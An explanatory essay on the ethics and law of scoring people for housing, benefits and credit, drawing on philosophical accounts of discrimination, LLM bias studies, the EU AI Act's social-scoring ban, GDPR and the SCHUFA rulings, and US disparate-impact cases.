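Mazeika and colleagues offer reasonable evidence that the answers are not random. The largest models they tested contradicted themselves in fewer than 1% of triples, and utilities fitted to some of the models' choices could predict others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms the second finding for seven newer models, whose utilities correctly predicted 93% of new choices about countries. But it reports a gap between these preferences and how the models behaved in other experiments. *LLMs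 Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently when the context of use changed.

The evidence suggests that models answer forced-choice questions about nationality consistently, but not that they apply a fixed value for each nationality in other tasks. This is only partly reassuring for a housing association, which must choose when two families want the last flat. If it leaves the choice to a model that rates them as equally deserving, a slight tendency in how the model breaks ties could decide who gets the home, and the same tendency would affect every such choice.

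### Testing a model on real files

Results from invented cases may not carry over to an association's own applications. Language models wrote all 1,200 of Rozado's documents, which were probably more uniform than letters from real applicants. Real files contain spelling mistakes, gaps and irrelevant details, and nobody knows whether these strengthen or weaken the effect of a name. Developers also often replace their models, and a new version may have different biases.

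The association could run similar tests on its own past files by swapping the names, reversing the order of the applicants, rewriting a letter in another dialect, and asking each question more than once. It would need roughly 500 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gender gap as large as the one Rozado found, and a model can make that many in an afternoon. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

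The association could not easily test its housing officers by giving each of them the same file under different names, because they would soon notice the repetition. For a fair comparison, it would give different versions of a file to different officers, and give the same versions to the model. It would then know how much a name influenced the officers and the model.

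## What makes sorting people morally wrong

Even if the association knew how much a name influenced its decisions, it would still have to explain why a record of unpaid rent may influence them but a name should not. Any way of sharing out too few flats, even a lottery, treats some applicants worse than others. Treating applicants differently therefore cannot be wrong in itself, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong in some cases.

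### Four accounts of wrongful discrimination

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argued that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them. To demean someone is to treat her as having less moral worth than others, from a position with enough power or status to put her down. A head teacher who divides an assembly hall by race demeans some pupils, whatever the teacher intends, because of what racial separation has meant, while dividing it by surname demeans nobody. On this view, a "good tenant" score risks demeaning people because its name makes it a judgement of them. The risk is greatest when the people with bad scores belong to a group that others already look down on.

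In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. On this view, a score that kept poor families in hostels for little gain to anyone else would be wrong even if it insulted nobody.

Eidelson (2015) argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it disrespects someone as a person. This respect has two parts, one concerned with equality and the other with autonomy. The association could fail on equality by caring less about how a refusal harms some households, and on autonomy by ignoring how an applicant has shaped her own life. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, doubts that accounts based on a decision-maker's state of mind suit software,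 which has none. But the board that chose the target, the threshold and the consequence does have states of mind.

Sophia Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* adds a concern with people's freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks. In 2012 a Colorado baker refused to make a wedding cake for two men. Another shop gave them one free, but they did not feel that this put the matter right. Moreau suggests that the refusal had made their sexuality something they had to think about when buying a cake.

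Nobody has a right to complete freedom of this kind. A pilgrim whose holy site is remote has to pay more to travel, but nobody wrongs her. Moreau thinks a person has a right to such a freedom when denying it would fail to respect her as equally capable of running her own life. That depends partly on whether the burden comes from her own choices or from other people's assumptions, and on how important the affected plans are to her. A single mother could therefore object if she had to plan her home search around landlords' belief that single mothers are unreliable.

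Moreau counts the loss of deliberative freedom as one of three wrongs, along with unfairly subordinating people and denying them basic goods. Any one of these is enough to make discrimination wrongful. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, objects that the loss of deliberative freedom is not a distinct ground. The objection has some force, because Moreau relies on respect for people as equals to decide who has a right to that freedom. Still, the idea captures the burden of having to keep a trait constantly in mind, which the other accounts can leave out.

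### Four hard cases

On all four accounts, a landlord who despises an ethnic group and turns its members away acts wrongly. The accounts differ more over the cases below. In the second case, a few past tenants who applied online after midnight happened to have bad tenancies, so the model now marks down anyone who applies at that hour.

| Case | Demeaning (Hellman) | Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Disrespect (Eidelson) | Lost freedom (Moreau) |
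|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate score built on group statistics | Wrong if the grouping marks people as inferior | Wrong if it costs badly off people more than it benefits others | Wrong if it ignores evidence of her own choices | Wrong if assumptions about her group limit where she can live |
| A penalty for applying after midnight | Not wrong, since the trait has no social meaning | Bad if a better score would avoid it | Wrong if nobody cared enough to check | Hardly wrong, if she can as easily apply by day |
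| One flawed score used by every landlord | Wrong if the excluded become a despised class | Wrong, and severely so | Wrong if landlords know the effect and ignore it | Wrong, since it closes off most homes |
| One score used either to help or to refuse | Either use can demean | Refusal harms, help rarely does | Either use can ignore her choices | Refusal removes an option, an offer she can decline does not |

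The midnight penalty shows that a decision can be foolish and harmful without being discrimination. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, similarly argues that one employer who rejects left-handed people may merely be irrational, but if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere, handedness would begin to determine their place in society. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, also concludes that disadvantaging a group with no social significance may not be morally objectionable. The association should still check who applies after midnight, because if they are mostly shift workers and parents of small children, the trait is less arbitrary than it looks.

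Whether a score leads to help or refusal also changes which mistakes matter. Thomsen compares a tumour test with a parole decision. Any mistake about a tumour is bad for the patient, but a prisoner loses from any high-risk rating, even a correct one, and gains from a mistaken low one. A score used to refuse homes is like the parole decision, while a score used to offer budgeting advice mainly fails the people it misses. Help can also demean people. If the association sent budgeting leaflets only to families of one ethnic group, many would feel insulted.

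### The right to be treated as an individual

In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. More than 150 people came to a sit-in. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, reads the protesters' leaflets as a demand that staff judge customers by their behavior, even if gay customers were rowdier on average.

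A refused tenant could make the same complaint about an accurate score:

1. People shape their lives partly through their own choices.
2. Anyone who makes an important decision about a person by predicting her behaviour owes it to her to consider what she has done herself.
3. A score built on group statistics considers only what other people did.
4. Therefore, an association that refuses her a home because of such a score wrongs her.

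Schauer objects in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement generalises. A reference from an applicant's last landlord predicts her conduct only because people who have paid their rent usually go on paying it. An officer who trusts her after an interview relies on how other people with the same manner turned out. If generalising about people wronged them, we would all wrong each other constantly. Beeghly gives the example of a lost child in a grocery store who looks for somebody in a uniform and expects help. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership, and it would be absurd to say that this wrongs the stranger. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, likewise treats profiling as a universal feature of human thought that is not wrong in itself, although particular profiles may place unreasonable burdens on people.

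The best reply is to give up the claim that generalising is wrong. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that the duty to treat people as individuals permits generalisation but requires respect for a morally important property of people. Eidelson (2019), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, describes the duty as taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal about her. The third premise then has to change, and the complaint becomes that this particular score gave too little weight to evidence of the applicant's own choices, which is true of only some scores.

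Suppose people of an applicant's age in her type of building have a 40% chance of a bad tenancy, but she has paid her rent on time for twelve years. If the association has that record and its model leaves it out, she has a good complaint. If the model gives the record proper weight and still produces a high score, she doesn't have that complaint, though she may have others. It is harder to say how much evidence the association has to look for. It could reasonably decline to interview every former neighbour, but it should at least read the rent record she attaches to her application.

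This right is narrower than the slogan suggests. Eidelson accepts that respect for individuality does not inherently require ignoring the information a person's race carries. A score that combined ethnic group with a full record of an applicant's choices could therefore satisfy the duty, and objecting to it would require another reason, such as Hellman's. Beeghly finds that Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's versions of the duty both escape the absurdity, but that neither explains wrongful stereotyping in general. That seems right, since the duty explains why an applicant's own record should count but not everything that can be wrong with a score.

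### Accurate scores in an unequal society

A score that accounts for every applicant's choices and predicts as well as the facts allow could still lead to far more refusals for a disadvantaged group. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that this would be troubling even if an all-knowing selector made the decisions. When disadvantage follows race or sex, people begin to treat these visible traits as signs of hidden ones. Members of the group learn to expect rejection and may stop developing skills that nobody will reward, which strengthens the original pattern. Because poorer people's neighbours and relatives are often poor too, each loss also makes the next more likely.

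Hellman argues instead that a decider *compounds* an injustice by taking an earlier wrong, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim still worse off. Suppose two applicants have the same score and short rental records, one because landlords illegally turned her away and the other because she lived abroad. Hellman can explain why only the first has a personal complaint. Eidelson considers the future effects on society, so the cause of her short record matters much less to him than whether refusing people like her would deepen a harmful pattern.

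Eidelson's approach is easier for the association to apply, because the association can count refusals by group but rarely knows why a particular record is short. However, the approach gives the first applicant no special claim. If she can show that illegal refusals caused her short record, it would be strange for the association to hold the record against her just because few other people were in her position.

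### One flawed score used by every landlord

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person who loses by it. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they apply the word to decisions that serve the decider's own aims badly. A lender that turns away good borrowers for no useful reason loses money. But the borrowers have no right to have the lender pursue profit efficiently, so Creel and Hellman conclude that a single arbitrary refusal does not wrong them. They make exceptions for cases such as a broken promise or published criteria that applicants relied on.

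A housing association fits Creel and Hellman's argument less well than a lender does because it exists partly to house people, so its mistakes defeat a purpose that applicants share. They could answer that the wrong would then be neglecting its duty to house people, not arbitrariness itself. The applicant would still have been wronged, which is probably what matters to her.

The moral judgement changes when many organisations make the same mistake. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used one firm's software to screen job candidates. Competing products can also share errors if their developers train them on the same data.

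Suppose that 900 good tenants each apply to ten landlords, and each landlord uses a score that leads them to wrongly refuse 10% of the tenants. There are 900 wrongful refusals in total, whether or not the landlords use the same score. If their errors are independent, a given tenant has a one in ten billion chance of being refused by all ten. If they all use the same score, all ten refuse the same 90 people. Each landlord's error rate is the same in both cases, and no landlord can see the problem in their own figures.

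Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary score does not provide one. Even an accurate score may not justify it if only the landlords benefit. The argument also depends on what people lose. Moreau, in *Access to Basic Goods*, calls a good basic if someone needs it to participate fully and equally in society, and a home surely qualifies. Many landlords need not be involved, since in a small town with only one affordable landlord, a single arbitrary refusal can exclude a family completely.

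Creel and Hellman propose keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision. Suppose there are five, and each wrongly refuses a different tenth of the good tenants. Every landlord still wrongly refuses 10% of good tenants on average. But a tenant whom one model misjudges now has only a one in five chance of being refused by each landlord, and about a one in ten million chance of being refused by all ten. The landlords lose almost nothing. However, choosing at random does not help anyone whom all five models misjudge, and models trained on the same records probably share many mistakes.

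### When a score only moves the burden

Randomly choosing between models spreads the refusals more widely but does not create more flats. If the association has 600 flats for 1,000 households, 400 will go without whatever score it uses. Suppose a new score moves 50 of those refusals from group A to group B without using group membership. The new score seems to discriminate indirectly, but the total number of refusals stays the same. If it causes no additional harm, then harm cannot explain what is wrong with it. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection to harm-based accounts of discrimination.

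Thomsen replies that the same refusal does not harm everyone equally. Suppose a refused household from group A typically spends two months in temporary accommodation, while one from group B spends five because it has no savings for a deposit and no relatives with spare rooms. Moving 50 refusals from A to B then adds 150 months in temporary accommodation without changing the number of refusals. Past discrimination often explains why members of one group have fewer resources to rely on.

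The second part of the reply is that the refusals can harm group B as a whole, including people who never applied for a flat. If people learn that the score leads the association to refuse group B more often, members of B may feel humiliated and lose trust in the association. Others may take the refusals as evidence that people from B are bad tenants and treat them worse elsewhere.

The reply answers the objection in the cases that usually worry people, but it has consequences that some will dislike. If group B were wealthy and secure, moving refusals onto its members might reduce the total harm, and the harm account would then support doing so. The second kind of harm also partly depends on people finding out. Sahlgren, whose account includes similar harms, accepts that secret algorithmic discrimination could be morally neutral in a narrow range of cases. Secrecy is a weak defence for the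 association, since the extra months in temporary accommodation would be just as long if nobody knew about the score.

Thomsen argues that unequal error rates don't explain what makes sorting people wrong, because the rates can be equalised by making one group worse off without helping another. In practice, though, reducing harm may require designers to know which groups people belong to and treat those groups differently, for example by setting a higher threshold for refusing the households that a refusal would hurt most.

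### What a moral label adds to a risk estimate

The association could refuse the same people whether it called its score "risk of arrears" or "bad tenant". Joel Feinberg's essay *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) helps explain why the name matters. Feinberg distinguished punishments from penalties, such as parking tickets. Both impose something unpleasant, but punishment also expresses resentment and disapproval of the person. A quarantine order can confine someone for as long as a short prison sentence without expressing any blame.

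Refusing an applicant because of the risk of arrears resembles quarantine, at least in that it expresses no condemnation. Calling her a bad tenant condemns her for something she has not done. The label is also often false, since most of the applicants flagged in the association's first table would have been good tenants. The association could truthfully tell each of them only that tenants with similar records fell behind more often.

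The *presumption of innocence* offers some support for this objection. It requires a criminal court to acquit unless the prosecution proves guilt. On a narrow reading, it applies only to criminal charges, so a landlord who declines a risky applicant does not violate it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff has defended a broader civic trust, in which citizens treat one another as law-abiding unless they have good reason not to. On that view, an office that labels a claimant a "likely fraudster" because of what similar people did comes close to accusing her without evidence that she did anything wrong. The office can still protect itself without accusing anyone, for example by checking a random sample of claims, just as a landlord can ask every tenant for the same deposit.

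A neutral name removes the insult only if staff also stop treating the score as a judgement of character. If the association put the people it refused in "band D", applicants and staff would soon learn what band D meant. The family would also still need somewhere to live, whatever the category was called.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Suppose a housing officer reads the score, concludes that the applicant is unreliable, and then offers her a flat anyway. Some philosophers think the officer may still have wronged her by believing this. Rima Basu calls this *doxastic wronging*, from the Greek word for belief. One of her examples is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Basu argues that the woman wronged him by what she believed as well as by what she said, even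 if most Black men in the building were attendants.

One objection is that people cannot choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, and should believe what the evidence supports. Basu responds that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. On this view, a statistic that justifies guessing which bus will be late may not justify believing that a stranger is a servant or a cheat. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that most of these beliefs already fail ordinary standards of evidence, because the people who hold them overlook alternatives or trust a stereotype too much. Gardiner sees nothing wrong with holding a belief that fits all the evidence. David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs wrong people at all, and look for the wrong in related things such as actions.

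The critics explain the coat case more simply, since the woman gave an order based on a guess. Basu's view seems more plausible for people who are close to each other. She and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled, and whose spouse concludes that the alcoholic has relapsed. Many people would feel owed an apology for that belief, even if the smell was good evidence. An applicant is not close to a housing officer, but she too may reasonably mind what the officer thinks of her.

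The officer can use the score without forming the disputed belief that this applicant is unreliable. A score of 0.4 is a forecast based on other tenants, and it does not support that belief, because most people with the same score were not bad tenants.

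## What the law forbids and what rights people have

The law mostly regulates what data a housing association uses, how it treats an applicant as a result, and what it must tell her. A housing officer's private beliefs about her are largely outside its scope. No single statute covers all of this, so an applicant who objects to her score may need to rely on an AI law, an equality law, a data protection law or a constitution, depending on where she lives and what went wrong.

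### The EU ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(c) bans *social scoring* and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each part of the ban. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

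The ban covers both public bodies and private companies that sell or use AI systems. It applies only to systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Commission reads these terms broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address and reliability, even if a program has only inferred or predicted them. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A single rating based on one narrow context would probably fall outside the ban, but a score based on an applicant's credit history and earlier tenancies covers several years.

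For the ban to apply, the score must also lead, or be able to lead, to worse treatment. Selecting someone for a fraud inspection counts, even if the inspection does her no harm. The score need not be the only cause, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role. It can also come from another organisation. A landlord therefore cannot escape the ban just by having an employee sign off each refusal or by buying scores from a screening company.

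Many ordinary scoring systems meet all these conditions, so whether the law forbids them depends largely on one final condition. The worse treatment must either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. The Commission gives examples of cases that do and do not meet this condition.

| Use of the score | The Commission's view |
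|---|---|
| A welfare agency estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms | Banned, because the data have no apparent connection with fraud |
| A town scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits partly over late library books or too little volunteering | Banned, because the penalty is out of proportion |
| A credit agency decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics | Banned |
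| A lender scores customers on their income, expenses and debts | Allowed, if it follows consumer protection law |
| An insurer charges a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding | Allowed, if the increase is proportionate |
| An online shop gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods | Allowed, because other customers keep the standard process |
| An authority uses records of behaviour in a refugee camp to decide on resettlement | Allowed, if it follows migration law |

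The last example is hard to reconcile with another in the guidelines, where the Commission says the ban may apply to cameras and motion sensors that help assess who might abscond from refugee camps. Both systems monitor people who cannot easily leave, and an authority could collect data for one and later use it for the other.

The association's rent and complaint records come from housing, so using them to allocate flats looks safe under the first alternative. Adding applicants' social media posts would be much riskier. The Commission says the ban can also cover preferential treatment, such as priority for housing, so the association couldn't avoid it by saying it only rewards good tenants. If an authority investigated, the association and its software firm would each have to show that the data were relevant and lawfully collected, that the system worked as intended, and that any worse treatment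 was proportionate.

Proportionality is easier to judge when an institution punishes something a person has done, because officials can compare, say, a late library book with the loss of a benefit. But the association's model flags people because of what similar tenants did. An applicant who has never missed a payment or disturbed a neighbour has done nothing to weigh against the loss of a home. If that alone made refusing her disproportionate, much of the credit scoring that the Commission allows would be disproportionate too.

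The Commission largely avoids this problem by pointing to laws that specify which data a particular kind of assessment may use. The Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, requires lenders to use relevant financial information and forbids them to take data from social networks. EU law seems to have no such rules for tenant screening, so landlords and regulators would have to argue about relevance case by case.

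Regulators have done little enforcement so far. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices. The industries it inspected included telemarketing, so a housing association can learn little from the inspections about how a regulator would treat a tenant score.

### Predicting crime from personality

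Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality, whether someone will commit a crime. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour. The preamble's reason for the ban is that authorities should judge people on what they have actually done.

One of the European Commission's examples is a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another is a tool that rates a child as a likely offender partly because a sibling or friend has a high rating.

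The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A system can also fall outside the ban if it uses other information, but the Commission says this information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so adding one trivial fact to a personality profile would not be enough. Tools for predicting reoffending that use more than a profile are usually classed as high-risk, which places duties on the people who build and use them.

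The guidelines also exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offences. The last exclusion matters for benefits offices, because many countries treat a wrongly completed form as an administrative matter. Much of what Rotterdam labelled "fraud" might not count as crime, in which case only the social scoring ban could apply. By contrast, a tax authority that used dual nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for criminals would probably break both bans.

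### China's social credit system

China's "social credit system" is a set of separate programmes, not the single government score for every citizen that news reports often describe. The State Council published a plan for the system in 2014. The central bank keeps records of borrowing, as credit bureaus do elsewhere. Regulators record whether businesses follow the rules, and these records make up much of the system. Government bodies also publish blacklists. The best known names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt they could afford to pay, and the courts can stop them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets.

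Some cities have also tried points schemes. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for good deeds such as volunteering, and lost some for offences such as breaking traffic rules. Journalists have sometimes confused the state's system with Sesame Credit, a private score from the company behind the payment app Alipay. In December 2020 the central government told officials that they needed a basis in law or national policy before recording conduct as untrustworthy or penalising people for it.

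The real system can still be harsh. A court that bars a debtor from fast trains is using travel to enforce an unrelated obligation, and publishing debtors' names shames them as well as pressing them to pay. But most of this works through lists and databases that need no AI. The EU ban might therefore cover a town that used machine learning to score its residents' trustworthiness, but the AI Act would not apply to a town where clerks added up points from a printed table, even if the consequences were similar. Residents of the second town would have to rely on privacy and equality law.

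### Equal treatment

EU law distinguishes *direct discrimination*, treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from *indirect discrimination*, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers housing, a landlord generally cannot justify direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the landlord has to prove that there was none.

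A proxy feature can lead to either direct or indirect discrimination. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had put meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, and about 1.7 metres high elsewhere, saying that people in the district tampered with them. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The Court of Justice held that she could bring a claim, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Even as a neutral rule, it was hard to justify because it stigmatised everyone in the district, including residents who had never touched a meter. A landlord who marked down applicants from a postcode because of its residents' reputation could face the same argument.

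Accurate statistics are not always a defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of sound actuarial data. A tenant score that used an applicant's sex would face a similar legal problem, even if men did fall behind with the rent more often.

US law has a similar distinction, between *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. The second began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests, which excluded far more Black than white applicants and had no demonstrated connection to job performance. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Congress later wrote a three-step test into employment law. First, the worker shows that a practice disproportionately excludes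 a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can also bring disparate impact claims in housing.

Since 1978, US agencies have used a rule of thumb for the first step in employment cases. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's, they usually treat this as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose the association applied the rule to its complaints model, which flagged 14% of group A and 28% of group B. The model would accept 86% of A and 72% of B. B's acceptance rate is 84% of A's, so the model would pass. But it would refuse people from group B twice as often, so the same figures can look acceptable or alarming depending on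 whether a court compares acceptances or refusals. Courts can also look at statistical significance, and with 500 people in each group, a gap this size would almost never arise by chance.

The federal government has mostly stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. The federal employment regulator then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue under the employment and housing laws, and many states have their own laws. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how other applicants scored. If no regulator demands the data, she may have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether she has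 a case.

Mary Louis, the renter whom an apartment complex refused after screening her with SafeRent's service, was one of the people who sued the company. They argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers, partly because it counted debts unrelated to rent and left out the value of the voucher. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert had validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was unlawful.

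The most closely watched US case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, and the claims were still allegations when Hale reported on them in June 2026.

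The 2024 ruling could matter more than the eventual result because a claim against the supplier lets applicants combine rejections from many employers. If only employers were responsible, each could point out that its own rejections were too few to prove anything.

### Reasons and human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

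For years companies could argue that no one had made an automated decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, supplies banks and shops with estimates of how likely people are to pay. If a bank turned someone down, SCHUFA could say the bank had decided, while the bank could say it had only followed the score. Members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, noted in a question to the government that such scores can also determine whether someone is able to rent a home.

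In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding on a contract. The ruling prevents two companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing one decision between them. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, says the ruling significantly strengthened consumers' rights. In an Austrian case from June 2026 (gesetzefinden.at, 2026), a mail-order company's system could automatically refuse to let customers pay later if their score was too low, so it is hard to claim that the score was only advice.

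Applicants still had to prove that the score had decided the matter, usually without seeing the bank's files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), under these rulings, if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts should presume that the score caused the refusal unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

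In *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, Rijo (2026) reports that the written reasons also require SCHUFA, where a score was decisive, to explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or recent credit applications, and how it weighed these ratings against each other. SCHUFA can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. But it won its appeals against the court in Dresden, which had ordered it to disclose more. That court must now hear the cases again and decide score by score. The top civil court's judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

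Hubrig objects that a person can now demand a full explanation only after a score has harmed her. The objection is especially strong for housing. By the time an applicant learns in March that SCHUFA gave too much weight to an old credit card application, the flat she was refused in January has gone to someone else. She can ask in advance which data SCHUFA holds and correct mistakes, but she cannot demand to know how much each item counts. SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed scores with a new one, based on twelve criteria, that it presents as more transparent. Publishing the criteria for everyone would help applicants before they are refused, which a court order about past scores cannot do.

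Germany has also added a new section, § 37a, to its data protection law, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) reports that credit scores may no longer use age, sex, name, bank account transactions or address data. In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities explain that the section permits some automated scoring as well as restricting it, because it creates an exception to the ban in Article 22. They add that organisations should take the section's lists of data into account even if a human makes the final decision.

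In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a system that checked air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and other serious crime. The court required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria that would help them recognise false positives and avoid discrimination. A housing officer who confirms every flag in ten seconds would not meet that standard, although the court was interpreting a law about passenger data, not the GDPR.

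US renters have a narrower right. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must tell her and name the company that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute errors. This would help an applicant whose report lists another person's eviction, but it gives applicants few grounds to challenge a score based on correct facts.

### Benefits and due process

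When a government judges whether claimants are honest or needy, constitutional and human rights also apply. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. Court decisions elsewhere about automated systems go further, because they concern everyone a system might check.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, failed to strike a fair balance with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The law let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and benefits, to produce a list of people who merited investigation. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and campaign groups and two individuals sued. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a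 legitimate aim and that new technology can help. But the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might then adjust their behaviour. As a result, nobody outside government could check whether the system was accurate or discriminated against poorer residents and migrants. The government did not appeal.

The court based its judgment on secrecy and weak safeguards, and never had to decide what makes a claimant suspicious. A government could try to comply by publishing its indicators, which would at least let people dispute them. The ruling did not end secret fraud scores in the country, since Rotterdam ran its model until 2021.

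South African judges looked more closely at what a system measured. In 2020 the government introduced a small monthly grant, now worth 370 rand (about $23), for people without an income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated the results of automated bank and database checks as final. Appeals were also online. The number of recipients fell from about 16 million at first to 5.6 million by 2022, though the government estimated that the grant was meant for about 18.3 million people. The income limits also changed, so the software was not the only cause of the drop.

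One check treated any deposit in a bank account as income, though it might be a loan or money the applicant had received for a neighbour who had no account. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026.

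The checks seem to have been fairly simple comparisons of records with rules, which is a reason not to judge machine learning by this case. But a more advanced system would raise the same legal problem. If a model learned from thousands of past refusals that deposits mean income, it would wrongly turn down the same people, and they would find it harder to work out why.

### Duties that start in December 2027

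The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could prevent some of these problems before anyone goes to court. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications and some systems that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, explain the system to its users and make human oversight possible. Some organisations that use these systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

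These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and on predicting crime from personality | 2 February 2025 (unchanged) |
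| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and users. These sections also contain the rights assessment, and Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) confirms that it too begins on 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but that right will probably have little effect until the classification rules apply.

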